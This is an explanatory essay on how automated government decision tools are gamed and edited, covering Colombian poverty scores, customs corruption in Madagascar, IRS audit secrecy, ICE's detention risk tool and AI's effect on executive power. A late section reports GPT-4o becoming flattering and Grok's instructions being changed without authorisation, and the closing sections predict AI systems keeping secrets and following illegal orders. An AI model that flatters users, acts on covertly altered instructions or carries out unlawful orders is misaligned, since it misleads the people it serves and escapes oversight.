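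In the United States, Colorado has piloted tools to help staff decide unemployment claims more accurately and quickly, according to Afane and colleagues. New Hampshire is testing an assistant that gathers more complete information when someone first makes a claim. Gathering information seems a sensible first use, because missing facts cause many of the models' mistakes and an unnecessary question does the claimant little harm.

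Even a tool that only writes summaries can lead to wrong decisions. The transcript of an asylum interview can run to many pages, and the claim may depend on one date or one remark about a relative. If the summary omits that detail, an official who reads only the summary will refuse the claim for reasons that look sound. The Home Office's tool therefore remains an aid to the decision only if officials have time to read the transcript too, but the main reason to have a summary is to save that time.

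## Who games fixed criteria once they are known?

A machine can apply fixed criteria perfectly and still decide wrongly if people have changed the facts it works from. Applicants who know the criteria have an obvious reason to do this. The officials who enter the facts or build the cases may have one too, and some of the largest known examples involve them.

### When does gaming pay?

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) starts from the finding that children tend to do better at school if their parents own many books. A school could use this to choose pupils, but only until parents heard about it and bought large numbers of books without reading them.

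In their model, a designer publishes a rule, and each person then decides whether to change something about themselves before the designer applies it. Someone whose true features are x presents whichever features y give the highest value of

f(y) − c(x, y)

where f(y) is what the decision is worth to them and c(x, y) is the cost of making x look like y. In other words, people change a feature when the gain from a better decision exceeds the cost of the change.

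Suppose a benefit worth $1,200 is open to anyone with savings of $5,000 or less, and hiding each $1,000 of savings costs $300 in fees and trouble. An applicant with $6,000 can hide $1,000 and gain $900. One with $8,500 has to hide $3,500, which costs $1,050 and leaves a gain of $150. Above $9,000, hiding enough money costs more than the benefit is worth. If everyone hides savings whenever they gain by it, the agency will see many applicants reporting exactly $5,000 and none reporting between $5,000 and $9,000.

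A designer who expects this could lower the limit to $1,000. Hiding enough to qualify would then be worthwhile only for people with less than $5,000, so the benefit would go to the people it was meant for. Hardt and colleagues would count that as a success, because they judge a rule by how well it sorts people when everyone responds to it in their own interest. But an honest applicant with $3,000 would get nothing, and a public agency can hardly adopt a rule that works only if eligible people lie.

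### Gaming or compliance?

Published criteria are supposed to change behaviour. A driver who sees the speed limit and slows down is complying, and so is a factory owner who installs a filter to pass an inspection. Gaming changes the measurement without changing what it is meant to measure, as when a driver brakes for a camera, then speeds up again. Gaming can be legal, like buying books, or fraudulent, like hiding savings.

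The same criterion can produce either response. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, 2026) describes a lender that scores applicants partly on a credential, which they can earn but not forge, and partly on a self-reported statement of assets, which they can easily fake. With the paper's figures converted to dollars, a loan is worth $1,000 to the applicant, earning the credential costs $600, and faking the statement costs $200. An applicant caught faking loses the loan and another $1,000.

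If the lender checks 5% of statements, the expected loss from getting caught is $100, so faking costs $300 in all and the applicant fakes. If it checks 40%, faking costs $1,000 and the applicant earns the credential instead, even though the scoring rule is the same. At 20%, faking and earning the credential would cost the same.

### Colombia's poverty score

Between 1994 and 2003, Colombian municipalities interviewed about 18 million people in the poorer neighbourhoods of towns and cities. A computer program turned their answers about housing, utilities, education and family circumstances into a score from 0 (poorest) to 100. Urban families scoring 47 or less could get subsidised health insurance. The central government supplied the questionnaire and the program, but municipal staff conducted the interviews and entered the answers.

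Some time after July 1997, the government explained the formula to municipal officials in a presentation and a pamphlet. Camacho and Conover (2010), in *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, found no clear break in scores at the cutoff of 47 before then. From 1998, far more people scored just below the cutoff than just above it, and the gap kept growing. National household surveys, which had no effect on anyone's benefits, showed no such break.

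Applicants did some of the gaming. Camacho and Conover mention stories of people hiding possessions and families borrowing and lending children. But other evidence suggests that officials took part too. About 415,000 people had answers suspiciously similar to those of others in the same municipality and month, and 97% of them scored below the cutoff. In one day, one municipality recorded interviews with about 45,000 people from different neighbourhoods, all with a score of 31 and the same supervisor, coordinator and data-entry clerk.

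Officials seem to have done this to win votes. The break at 47 was larger where elections for mayor were closer, and there were signs that it was smaller where more people read newspapers or belonged to community organisations. Before officials had the formula, they carried out more interviews around elections, because many people then still believed that an interview was enough to qualify. The manipulation amounted to 7% of Colombia's national health and social security budget, according to *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020).

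When Camacho and Conover recalculated the scores from the recorded answers, the results mostly matched the original scores. So the program was usually working correctly, and an audit of its code would have missed most of the fraud. To find it, an auditor would have had to revisit some of the homes.

Colombia's government had given the formula to the people who controlled the answers, which is different from publishing it so that residents and journalists can check how officials use it. If newspapers did restrain officials, wider publication might have helped, so this case does not show that Colombia should have kept the formula secret.

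The sharp cutoff also made cheating easier to excuse. In 1993, people with a score of 47 had an average income of about $49 a month, compared with $36 for those scoring 25 or less and $682 for those scoring 75 or more. An official who changed a score from 49 to 46 was probably helping a family almost as poor as one that qualified honestly.

### Paying Kenyans to look rich

A designer can rely more on features that are harder to fake. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, tested this in Nairobi with an app that recorded how people used their phones. Lenders in Kenya use similar apps to decide who gets a loan.

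The researchers first measured how easily the 1,557 participants could change their habits. In some weeks they paid people for a single behaviour, such as three shillings for every text sent in the evening. Estimates in an online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (2026) imply that a reward of one US cent per action would lead a typical person to send about 29 more texts a week but make only about two more calls. Getting other people to call them was harder still.

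They then offered up to 1,000 shillings, about $10, to anyone the app classified as a high earner. One version of the app used a standard statistical rule, which rewarded calls and penalised texts because richer people made more calls and sent fewer texts. A second version adjusted for gaming by cutting the penalty for each text by about 80% and the reward for each call by about 20%. Some participants saw the formula in plain language, along with sliders that showed how much they would earn by changing their behaviour.

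Showing people the formula reduced the standard rule's performance by 23%, but the second version's by only 9.3%. The designers cut the loss by more than half by choosing different weights.

The experiment was a fairly weak test of gaming, because the stakes were small and participants had only a week to respond to each formula. Benefit claimants might have years to find easier tricks or buy advice. The rules also predicted income poorly to begin with, since a simple formula based on phone use explained only about 2% of the differences in people's incomes. In the 2020 version of the study, Björkegren and colleagues estimated that gaming was 2.5 times as easy for someone at the 90th percentile of gaming ability as for someone at the 10th. A published score can therefore favour people who are good with phones over people with the same income who are not.

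A separate theoretical paper, *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (2019), shows why an agency may find it hard to keep such a rule. Suppose the best weight for a feature that people can fake is 0.6. With a weight that low, people fake less, so the feature becomes more informative, and an analyst who studies the new data will calculate a weight of 0.75. If the agency then raises the weight to 0.75, people will fake more again. This is a good argument for fixing a score's weights in advance instead of re-estimating them whenever new data come in.

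### 280 grams of crack cocaine

Enforcers can game criteria to make a penalty harsher. In 2010, the US Congress raised the amount of crack cocaine that triggers a ten-year mandatory minimum sentence in federal court from 50 grams to 280 grams. *Racial Disparities in Federal Sentencing* (Tuttle 2025) found that the share of cases at 280 grams then rose sharply, with a disproportionately large rise for Black and Hispanic offenders.

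Drug dealers are unlikely to have caused this, because a dealer who knew the law would try to carry slightly less than 280 grams. An earlier version, *Bunching at Punishment Cliffs* (Tuttle 2018), found that cases were missing from just below the threshold, not from above it. That suggests somebody was raising smaller amounts rather than rounding larger ones down out of mercy. Prosecutors seem most likely to have done this, since they decide which drugs to include in a case and what evidence of quantity to present.

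Whoever decides what drug quantity to record can choose whether a ten-year minimum sentence applies, and the choice looks like a measurement. A machine that calculated sentences from the recorded weight would give the same sentence to everyone with 280 grams on file, including people who had sold less.

### Madagascar's random inspectors

Random assignment should be harder to game than a score because it doesn't depend on any feature that people can change. At Madagascar's main port, official rules required a computer to assign import declarations to customs inspectors at random, so that an importer's broker could not arrange for a friendly inspector to handle a shipment. This matters because Madagascar collects 48% of its tax revenue at the border, according to VoxDev's *Corruption in Customs*.

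Chalendard, Fernandes and colleagues (2023), in *Corruption in Customs*, checked whether declarations were assigned to inspectors at random by looking for brokers and inspectors who were paired more often than chance would predict. If a broker submits 200 declarations and there are ten inspectors, each inspector should get about 20. If one gets 60, chance is not a believable explanation.

The declarations that were not randomly assigned carried a higher risk of tax evasion, yet inspectors cleared them faster and were less likely to call them fraudulent. An earlier version of the study, *Technology (Ab)use and Corruption in Customs* (2020), estimated that honest handling would have raised the tax on these declarations by 27%. The scheme cost about 3% of all taxes collected, and a few inspectors and brokers accounted for most of the loss.

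Customs then had a third party assign the inspectors. This disrupted the old scheme, but a new form of manipulation revived the corruption. So taking control of the machine away from the officials who benefit is not enough if they can influence who handles a case in some other way. Still, the random rule made the cheating visible. If managers had assigned inspectors by judgement, they could have explained the 60 declarations by saying the inspector knew the broker's trade.

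### The secret tax formula

Agencies often keep their criteria secret to prevent gaming. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the American tax agency, does not disclose the formula it uses to choose tax returns for audit. If it did, people could adjust a false return until it scored low enough to avoid an audit.

Keeping criteria secret can prevent gaming for a while. Some of the Kenyan participants were told that they could earn money by looking like high earners, but not how the app decided who was one. On average they made fewer calls and sent more texts, the opposite of what the rule rewarded, although the estimates are imprecise. But Hardt and colleagues consider secrecy an unreliable defence, because criteria leak and outsiders can often work them out from past decisions. Secrecy also doesn't stop officials who already know the criteria, like those in Colombia.

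Keeping the criteria secret can also hide bad choices. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2025) estimated that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers, although it did not use race to select returns and doesn't record it. Audits are rare for everyone, and the gap was 0.81 to 1.24 percentage points, according to Procedurally Taxing's *Racial Disparities in IRS Audits*.

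Much of the disparity arose among people who claimed the earned income tax credit, which supplements low wages. Nonprofit Quarterly's *Looking for Tax Money in All the Wrong Places* reports that Black taxpayers account for 21% of claims for the credit and 43% of audits of those claims. By those figures, a Black claimant was about 2.8 times as likely to be audited as a non-Black claimant.

Elzayn and colleagues trace much of this gap to the IRS's decision to prioritize finding people who had claimed too much in refundable credits, which the government pays even to people who owe no tax. If the IRS had instead looked for the largest total underpayment, while auditing just as many claimants of the credit, a smaller share of the people audited would have been Black. Auditors would have spent more time on business income and less on whether a claimant's children qualified. Each audit would have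 cost more, but the IRS would have found more unpaid tax.

The IRS could have published that priority without revealing the formula. Taxpayers can't work out how to overclaim credits without getting caught just from knowing that auditors look for overclaimed credits. Publishing the priority might encourage business owners to underreport their income, since they would learn that they were a lower priority. But many of them have probably guessed that already, and auditing more of them would be a better response than secrecy.

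Many organisations keep their formula secret and retrain it regularly, so that it changes as people learn to game it. In a simulation by Björkegren and colleagues, gaming raised a standard rule's error from 0.27 to almost 4,000. Three rounds of retraining reduced it to 4.4, and a thousand rounds to 1.96. A rule that anticipated the gaming had an error of 1.94 from the start. The researchers chose the numbers to make the problem vivid, but an agency that relies on retraining will make mistakes about real people each time it has to catch up.

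### Publish the rule but not the sample

An agency can instead publish the eligibility rule, the share of claims that officials will verify and the penalty for lying, and withhold only which claims they will verify.

In the savings example, the applicant with $6,000 gains $900 by hiding $1,000. If an official finds the money, the applicant loses the $1,200 benefit and pays any fine. The table shows how often the agency must check claims to make hiding money unprofitable, assuming that officials always find it when they check.

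| Fine for hiding savings | Share of claims the agency must check |
|---|---|
| None | 75% |
| $1,200 | 37.5% |
| $7,800 | 10% |
| $88,800 | 1% |

The bottom row costs the agency the least, but checks sometimes accuse honest people, and a wrongly accused claimant would owe $88,800. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti show that an organisation that doesn't bear the harm of false accusations will prefer severe penalties and few checks, while a planner who counts that harm will prefer milder penalties and more checks. Michigan's unemployment agency, for example, bore little of the harm from its false findings of fraud until claimants sued. The researchers also find that an agency should check only often enough to deter gaming, because further checks add false accusations but prevent little fraud.

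Choosing the sample at random also prevents claimants from avoiding a check by changing a feature, and the results show how much fraud there is, which Britain's benefits department could not say about its advances. But random checks waste effort on honest people, as the factory inspections in Gujarat did. An agency could reasonably use a risk score for most of its checks and a lottery for the rest, so that even people with low scores have some chance of being checked.

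The agency's own staff must not be able to rig the lottery. The agency could announce a formula that combines each claim's file number with the winning numbers of a public lottery drawn after the deadline. Nobody could know the sample beforehand, and anyone with the list of file numbers could verify it later. Madagascar's customs could assign inspectors the same way, though it would also have to stop brokers from withdrawing a declaration and resubmitting it in the hope of getting a friendlier inspector.

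### Harder features and softer cutoffs

Random checks cost money, so it also helps to choose criteria that are hard to fake. A bank's record of someone's savings is harder to alter than the person's own statement. A camera that measures average speed over a stretch of road is harder to fool than one that measures speed at a single spot. A letter that a language model will read is among the easiest things to change, so an agency that uses such a model should base its decisions on documents such as bank records wherever it can.

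Some features, such as age and past convictions, are hard to fake only because people can't change them at all, even through honest effort. A score built entirely from such features would be almost impossible to game, but it would also give people no reason to behave better.

Replacing the cutoff with a gradual scale may be cheaper than either remedy. In the example, applicants gain by hiding savings because going one dollar over the limit costs them the whole $1,200. Suppose the benefit instead fell by $240 for every $1,000 of savings above $5,000, reaching zero at $10,000. Hiding $1,000 would still cost $300 but would gain at most $240, so applicants would lose money by doing it even if the agency never checked. The agency would have to pay partial benefits to some people who now get nothing, or lower the starting point to stay within its budget. A gradual scale would also have given Colombian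 officials less to offer a family with a score of 49, and American prosecutors less reason to find the last few grams needed to reach a threshold.

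## Who can change the criteria, and what happens under pressure?

Officials who can't change the facts in a file may be able to change the formula instead. US immigration officials did this repeatedly with the Risk Classification Assessment (RCA), a tool that was supposed to limit detention to people who were dangerous or likely to abscond. From June 2017, it could no longer recommend releasing anyone.

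### A tool to limit detention

Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) detains people while the government decides whether to deport them. This is civil detention rather than punishment, and the Supreme Court has accepted it as a way to stop people from absconding or endangering others. By 2009, critics inside and outside the government complained that it had become indistinguishable from prison. The Obama administration developed the RCA partly in response. ICE first used it in Baltimore and Washington in July 2012 and had extended it to all its offices by the end of January 2013.

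*Manipulating Risk* (Evans and Koulish, 2020) reconstructs the formula from government records. The tool gives each person one score for danger to the public, based mainly on their criminal record, and another for risk of flight, which is lower if they have a family or a settled home. It rates each score low, medium or high. The original version combined the two ratings to recommend release, detention with the option of paying a bond, or detention without bond, or it left the decision to a supervisor. The supervisor always made the final decision, but had to explain any override.

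Suppose ICE arrests a man who crossed the border illegally in 2005, and the law allows it to release him. He lives with his American daughter in a house he has owned for years. The police have just charged him with driving without a licence, and he was convicted of the same offence three years ago. The table shows how successive versions of the tool would have treated him.

| Version | Danger score | Flight score | Recommendation |
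|---|---|---|---|
| July 2012 | 4 (low) | −5 (low) | Release |
| January 2014 | 4 (medium) | −12 (low) | Supervisor decides |
| February 2015 | 0 (low) | −4 (low) | Release |
| June 2017 | 0 (low) | 10 (high) | Detain, or supervisor decides |

The man is the same in every row. In 2014 ICE lowered the highest "low" danger score from 4 to 3, and in 2015 it stopped counting minor traffic offences. The last row assumes that ICE did not change his other scores in 2017. It relies on *Petitioners' Memorandum of Law* (2020), a brief in which Belsher, Hodgson and colleagues, lawyers for detainees, found that ICE had begun adding 14 points to the flight score of everyone who had entered without inspection. Previously, ICE added those points only for people who had arrived since the start of 2014.

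### Scores that followed the officers

In February 2013, supervisors were overriding a quarter of the tool's recommendations, and drink-driving was a common reason. The tool would recommend detention with bond, and in about 30% of these cases the supervisor refused bond. Some field offices detained every drink-driver automatically, while others set a standard bond of $25,000.

One of the tool's purposes was to end such differences between offices. But ICE told its staff that the tool did not replace local policy on bond, and in January 2014 it changed the scores to match what supervisors were already doing. It told field offices to expect "a decrease in the number of times supervisors need to override RCA recommendations". Evans and Koulish found that the new scores reflected supervisors' decisions to detain people with criminal records, rather than evidence that people the tool had rated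 low-risk were committing crimes after their release. They had also asked for the data behind the original scores, but received nothing that explained where those scores came from.

Some of the 2014 changes made the tool more lenient. It gave family ties more weight and began recommending release for people with a low danger score and a medium flight score. Other changes made the override rate a poor measure of agreement. When the tool leaves a decision to the supervisor, there is no recommendation to override and nothing to explain, so an agency can reduce overrides by having the tool make fewer recommendations.

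Koulish and Calvo (2019), in *The Human Factor*, analysed 1.4 million cases from 2012 to 2016, a period in which ICE used 19 versions of the tool. Officers objected more often to low-risk ratings than to high-risk ones, and the researchers concluded that ICE kept editing the formula to reduce these objections. Politics seems to have mattered too. The officers' union had endorsed Donald Trump, and as the 2016 election approached, the share of recommendations that officers objected to rose from about 4% to almost 14%, although the formula stayed the same.

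ICE has said that it judges how well the tool works by how often officers override it, according to *Injustice and the Disappearance of Discretionary Detention under Trump* (Koulish and Evans, 2020). That is a bad test for a tool meant to restrain those officers. If officers are too harsh, they will often override a good tool, and an agency that treats each override as a fault in the tool will edit it until it is as harsh as they are.

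The next major edit followed President Obama's announcement in November 2014 of new priorities for deportation, which included people who had entered the country illegally since 1 January 2014. ICE added that date to the flight score in February 2015. A recent arrival got 14 points, when 9 was enough for a "high" rating, and most ties to the community now counted for little or nothing. The date reflected whom the administration most wanted to deport but was of little use for predicting who would abscond.

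The tool also stopped recommending bond. In 2013, ICE in New York offered bond to just over a fifth of the people it detained when the law did not require it to. In 2016 it offered bond to one person.

### June 2017

In early 2017, President Trump ordered an end to "catch and release", the practice of letting people go while their immigration cases continued. New York supervisors overrode about 15% of the tool's recommendations for people with a low danger rating in February, and almost 40% by May. In June ICE removed the tool's ability to recommend release, and the override rate dropped quickly.

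Koulish and Evans argue that the officers in effect trained the formula by objecting to it. That fits the earlier edits well, but the evidence for the 2017 edit is weaker. In its email announcing the change, ICE said that all recommendations would now be "compliant" with the president's orders. Those orders could have caused both the overrides and the edit.

Hausman (2025), in *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions*, compared decisions shortly before and after 5 June 2017, when ICE changed the tool. Releases, including those on bond, fell from around 10% of decisions to around 5%. The new version recommended detention in more than nine cases out of ten, and officers were only slightly more likely to reject that advice than before. When they ordered a release, supervisors became more likely to overrule them. Hausman could not separate the effect of the harsher flight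 scores from that of the missing recommendation, since both changed together.

The edit would have made no difference if officers had been ignoring the tool, so the study is good evidence that a machine can change what officials do even when they are free to disagree with it. But before the edit, officers rejected well over half of the recommendations to release someone and almost none of the recommendations to detain. Bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city, by contrast, overrode more than half of the recommendations to detain. Hausman suggests that ICE officers may defer more because, unlike judges, they answer to superiors.

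So the tool did little to restrain harsh officers, but it worked well for managers who wanted more detention. A manager who relies on memos needs thousands of officers to read and apply them, whereas a software edit reaches every office at once. Koulish and Evans (2021), in *Punishing with Impunity*, suggest that who does the regulating may matter more than whether an agency uses rules or standards. The people who could edit the RCA's scores worked for the agency that the scores were supposed to restrain.

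### A year before the public knew

ICE did not announce the change, and detainees could not have discovered it from their own cases. The Intercept reported that detainees got a basic form with ICE's decision to detain them, but not their risk ratings or the tool's recommendation. Immigration judges, who could review the detention later, didn't see the tool's results either.

Reuters revealed the change in June 2018, and ICE confirmed it. ABA Journal's *ICE risk assessment tool now only recommends 'detain'* quotes an ICE spokesman saying the tool could still make recommendations on bond. The scoring records that Evans and Koulish obtained show that the tool had stopped making them in 2015.

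Getting those records had taken more than six years. When Evans, Koulish and their colleagues asked for the formula in 2014, the government replied that it had no such records. They sued, and signed a settlement the day before Trump took office in January 2017. The New York Civil Liberties Union (NYCLU) asked for data on the changed tool in July 2018 and also had to sue.

The NYCLU's data led to *Velesaca v. Decker*, a class action filed in February 2020 on behalf of people whom ICE's New York office had detained without bond. Judge Hellerstein's *Opinion & Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2020) gives the figures for people the tool rated low risk for both danger and flight. Before the June 2017 change, ICE released about 40% of them and offered bond to another 7%. Afterwards, it released 3% and offered bond to 1%.

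ICE denied having a policy of refusing release. It said it considered every case individually, and that most of the people it arrested had criminal convictions or pending charges. Those records do not explain the fall, because the comparison covers only people whom ICE's own tool rated low-risk. The 2017 edit also made a low flight-risk rating harder to get, so the people who still got one should, if anything, have been safer to release.

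In March 2020 Hellerstein ordered the New York office to stop using any practice stricter than those in place before 6 June 2017. ICE asked him to instead ban the office from denying release without considering each case. He refused, calling that wording "useless". In December, Belsher and colleagues told the court that the office was still using the 2017 version of the tool. An ICE official had testified that the office's only change was to add a worksheet on which officers recorded their reasons.

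The parties settled in March 2022. According to The Bronx Defenders' *Settlement Secures Right to Consideration of Release for People Arrested by ICE* (2022), ICE agreed to consider release in every case, to take account of disabilities and other vulnerabilities, and to consider what a person could afford when setting bond. It also agreed to train officers, document each decision and report regularly to the detainees' lawyers. These terms govern what officers must consider rather than what the software can recommend, which would be much easier to check.

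The settlement may not have changed much. In March 2025 the detainees' lawyers alleged that ICE had broken it. Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Reported* (2025) reports their claim that the New York office released one person and offered bond to nobody between January 2024 and February 2025, a detention rate of 99.8%. Joe Biden was president for most of that period, so if the figures are right, the practice outlasted the administration that introduced it. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Velesaca v. Decker* still lists the case as ongoing.

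ICE was still using risk classifications in August 2025, when it told a court that a man's classification required it to move him to a different jail. It is unclear whether the tool can once again recommend release.

### Changing the criteria in the open

Governments can change enforcement criteria just as drastically in public. In March 2021 Chicago lowered the threshold for speed-camera fines from 10 miles an hour over the limit to 6. The mayor had proposed the change in the city's budget, and drivers got warnings for several weeks before the fines began. In July 2022 opponents on the city council forced a vote on restoring the old threshold and lost 26 to 18.

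Ontario banned speed cameras from November 2025. The premier, Doug Ford, called them a cash grab. Researchers at Toronto's Hospital for Sick Children had found that cameras near schools led to a 45% drop in the share of drivers speeding, so the ban may well have made those roads more dangerous.

Both decisions may have been unwise, and money or votes may have influenced them. But drivers knew what the new rule was, when it started and which politicians to blame, whereas a detainee in New York in 2017 knew none of this.

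### Changing a model behind its instructions

An auditor who has both versions of a risk score can find the number that changed. A language model is harder to audit because its supplier can alter its behaviour without changing the agency's published criteria. The supplier might retrain the model and keep the same name, put hidden instructions ahead of the agency's own, or send some cases to a cheaper model.

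OpenAI publishes a document on how its models should behave, which says they should not flatter users. The document had not changed when, in April 2025, an update unintentionally made GPT-4o so flattering that OpenAI withdrew the update within days. The following month Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began mentioning "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI said that someone had bypassed its review process and changed the chatbot's instructions without authorisation. The company then began publishing the instructions.

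People noticed both changes quickly because the answers were so odd. They might never notice an instruction to be a little more sceptical of drivers' excuses. Suppose a city's model normally cancels 300 of the 1,000 fines that drivers appeal each month, and a hidden instruction reduces this to 270. The monthly figure typically varies by about 15 through chance alone, so officials could easily assume drivers had weaker excuses that month.

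The test cases that an agency needs for upgrades would help here too, if the city ran them every week, not only when it knew of a new version. With 1,000 old appeals and an otherwise consistent model, about 30 decisions would switch from "cancel" to "uphold", and the appeals could not be the reason, since they would be the same each week. The city should keep these test cases secret and make them look like ordinary appeals, so that the supplier can't treat them differently. If the city stored the model on its own systems, this would protect it from the supplier, but not from the city's own staff.

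### Ways to bind the editor

The strongest restraint is to put the criteria in a statute, so that only the legislature can change them. This would work better for a speeding threshold than for a risk score with hundreds of inputs. For a complicated score, the legislature could fix a few essential points and leave the details to the agency. Congress could have required, for example, that any detention tool be able to recommend release, and that only factors shown to predict danger or flight affect the ratings. Someone would still have to check that the software complied with the statute. Australia's benefits system kept cancelling payments automatically after the law had changed.

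Public notice is less burdensome. If ICE had been required to publish each version of the tool before using it, the *Velesaca* lawyers could have gone to court in 2017 instead of 2020. Publishing a risk score can help people game it, but most of the RCA's inputs, such as convictions and dates of entry, are hard for a detainee to fake. An agency with a better reason for secrecy could at least publish the recommendations its tool can make and the share of people who get each one, which would have been enough to expose the 2017 edit.

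A version log records what changed, when, and on whose authority. ICE recorded which version it used in each case, and researchers later relied on that record, but the public couldn't see it at the time. An agency could also print a fingerprint of the software on every decision letter. The fingerprint is a short code calculated from the program's files, and it changes if anyone alters even one character. A lawyer with two clients' letters could then see whether the program had changed between them, but not how.

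Logs and notices reveal a change but don't prevent it. Preventing it requires approval from outside the agency, which could come from a court, an independent auditor or a committee of the legislature, as long as the people who want the change can't dismiss whoever reviews it. An inspector who can only criticise has much less power. The ABA Journal article quotes a 2015 report by the Department of Homeland Security, ICE's parent department, which called the tool "not effective in determining which aliens to release", but ICE went on using it.

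A delay between announcing a change to the criteria and applying it gives opponents time to go to court or lobby legislators. But if the change corrects a mistake, people suffer from it for longer. One solution is to delay only changes that make penalties harsher or detention more likely, and let lenient ones take effect at once. Lenient changes would still need to be published, because an official could use one to help friends.

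Override rates are also worth publishing, separately for each kind of recommendation. ICE's overall rate obscured that officers rejected most advice to release people and almost no advice to detain them. An agency may respond to such figures by changing the tool instead of the officers' behavior, as ICE did. It should therefore also publish what happened to the people it released, including how many missed a hearing or committed a crime. If few of those the tool rated low-risk did either, frequent overrides would be a reason to retrain the officers rather than change the scores.

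### The case for letting people revise

Making criteria hard to change also makes mistakes hard to fix. The RCA had two errors that would have been permanent if nobody could have revised it. Its first version treated driving without a licence as a sign of danger, and under the 2014 version two such offences were enough for a medium rating. The 2015 edit that removed bond also corrected this. The tool also wrongly classified some people with charges related to domestic violence as subject to mandatory detention, although Congress had left those charges out of the mandatory detention law.

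Fixed criteria also face a democratic objection, because an agency that locks them in just before an election can bind a government that voters chose in order to change them. Americans elected a president in 2016 who had promised stricter immigration enforcement, and his supporters could reasonably ask why a formula written by the previous administration's officials should constrain him. Congress had voted on neither the original scores nor the later ones.

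This is a good argument for allowing revision, but not for allowing it in secret, because voters can't approve or punish a change they don't know about. The administration could have openly proposed to detain everyone the law allowed, and defended that in court. But in *Velesaca* the government's lawyers acknowledged that a policy of refusing release to everyone would conflict with the immigration statute and its regulations, at least without formal rule-making that let the public comment first. ICE edited the tool instead, and got much of the effect of such a policy without that process.

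The objection is stronger against outside approval and long delays, which an opposition could use to obstruct an elected government. It would help to require the reviewer to approve or reject a change within 60 days, with published reasons, and to let the legislature overrule a rejection by an ordinary vote. A government with enough support could then still change the criteria, but it would have to do so openly.

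## Does automation limit state power or concentrate it?

The Obama administration meant ICE's detention tool to restrain officers, but the tool gave their managers more control over them. Some legal scholars expect AI to have a similar effect across government. Others think automated decisions are easier to check than officials' decisions, and therefore harder to abuse. Both could be right, because the same system can take power from thousands of local officials and give it to whoever sets the criteria.

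### How power could move to the centre

Rozenshtein (2025), in *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, argues that AI will give American presidents far more control over their own government. His argument about officials has four steps:

1. A leader may have the legal right to direct every official but can't supervise them all, so officials keep some judgement of their own.
2. AI can apply the leader's preferences to every decision, including minor ones the leader never hears about.
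3. Officials can then no longer delay an order, interpret it loosely or quietly ignore it.
4. So taking discretion away from officials gives it to the leader.

Plenty of evidence shows that leaders struggle to control officials. Rozenshtein quotes President Truman's prediction that his successor Eisenhower, a former general, would give orders from the Oval Office "and nothing will happen". Florida's highway patrol had the same problem on a smaller scale with officers who gave discounts to speeding drivers.

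The claim that AI could carry a president's preferences into every decision is mostly a forecast. Rozenshtein imagines a model trained on a president's speeches, orders and social media posts. Officials would have to check their decisions with it, and the president would review a sample of its answers to keep it accurate. His main real-world example is from 2025, when the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), President Trump's cost-cutting team, used a language model to sort federal employees' replies to a mass email. He has since said that he doesn't know how far DOGE got.

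In *Executive Power in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, a published conversation with Rozenshtein, the law professor Jack Goldsmith objects that a president's preferences may be unstable, and that a model of the president's existing views would cut short the arguments between departments that presidents learn from. He is also very sceptical that the government could build such a system within three to five years. Rozenshtein replies that the model would only have to reflect the president's wishes better than today's officials do, and that even a 10% more powerful presidency would be a big change. He expects routine decisions to be the easiest place to start. For example, a government could score every asylum application with one model, which each new president could adjust to refuse more or fewer people.

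Some evidence supports that narrower claim. ICE roughly halved releases from detention by making one edit to its detention tool, and it didn't need a language model to do this.

However, discretion passes to the leader only if the leader controls the criteria. If the legislature sets a fixed speeding fine, a prime minister has no obvious way to charge an opponent more than anyone else. Rozenshtein's argument is strongest where the executive writes the criteria and can change them in secret.

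DiNapoli (2026), in *The Inevitable Presidential AI Model*, replies that the greater change would come from information flowing up to a single model in the Oval Office, rather than from preferences flowing down. Such a model could draw on data from every department and advise the president directly. DiNapoli's examples concern national security, but a president with access to tax records could also ask which of a rival's donors had underpaid, then order audits that were each well founded. Publishing the criteria for ordinary audits would not prevent that search. DiNapoli notes that most current restrictions on government AI come from executive orders and agency directives, which a president need not follow. Congress could still refuse to fund the model unless it recorded the president's questions and its own answers.

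DiNapoli considers such a model inevitable because company executives and federal employees already use AI in similar ways. Their use makes it likely that presidents will consult one, but it doesn't show how much they would rely on it.

### The list in the commissioner's safe

Officials' independence has sometimes protected a president's opponents. President Nixon wanted a tax commissioner who would pursue "our enemies and not go after our friends", according to Government Executive's *Nixon Sought IRS as Weapon* (1997). Johnnie Walters got the job, and in September 1972 Nixon's aide John Dean gave him a list of hundreds of people to audit, including staff and donors of George McGovern, Nixon's opponent in that year's election.

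Time's *More Evidence* reports that Walters told Dean it would be "disastrous" to act on the request. The Treasury secretary, George Shultz, looked at the list briefly and told Walters to do nothing. Walters locked it in a safe and gave it to congressional investigators the following year.

The agency's structure made it harder for Nixon to bypass him. According to Tax Notes, a 1952 reform had abolished all but one of the political appointments in the IRS, and Dean complained that the White House had failed to place Nixon's supporters there.

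According to Time, Nixon's aides sometimes had more success, so refusal was not a complete defence. Refusal may also be less common than the historical record suggests, because officials who refuse an improper order have more reason to talk about it later than those who obey. The independence that protected McGovern's donors can also frustrate a good policy. ICE officers exercised the same independence when they rejected most of their tool's recommendations to release people.

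### What a government loses with its officials

O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter (2026), in *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*, describe legal safeguards against illegal orders that could disappear if AI took over officials' work. American law protects federal employees who refuse to break the law, and those who do break it may face prosecution under a later president. Neither job protection nor the threat of prosecution affects software, so it will follow illegal orders unless its designers prevent it.

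Replacing officials with AI removes people who could expose abuses to the press. Insiders exposed the My Lai massacre in Vietnam and the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq. A government would build its AI systems to keep secrets, and might give them its most controversial work for that reason. AI can also act faster than courts. If an agency used it to freeze 10,000 bank accounts overnight, the owners could ask a judge to reverse the freeze only after it had taken effect.

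The refusals and leaks are documented, while the claim about AI is a prediction, though a fairly safe one for systems that nobody has designed to refuse. Robodebt's program, for example, had no mechanism for refusing to produce its letters.

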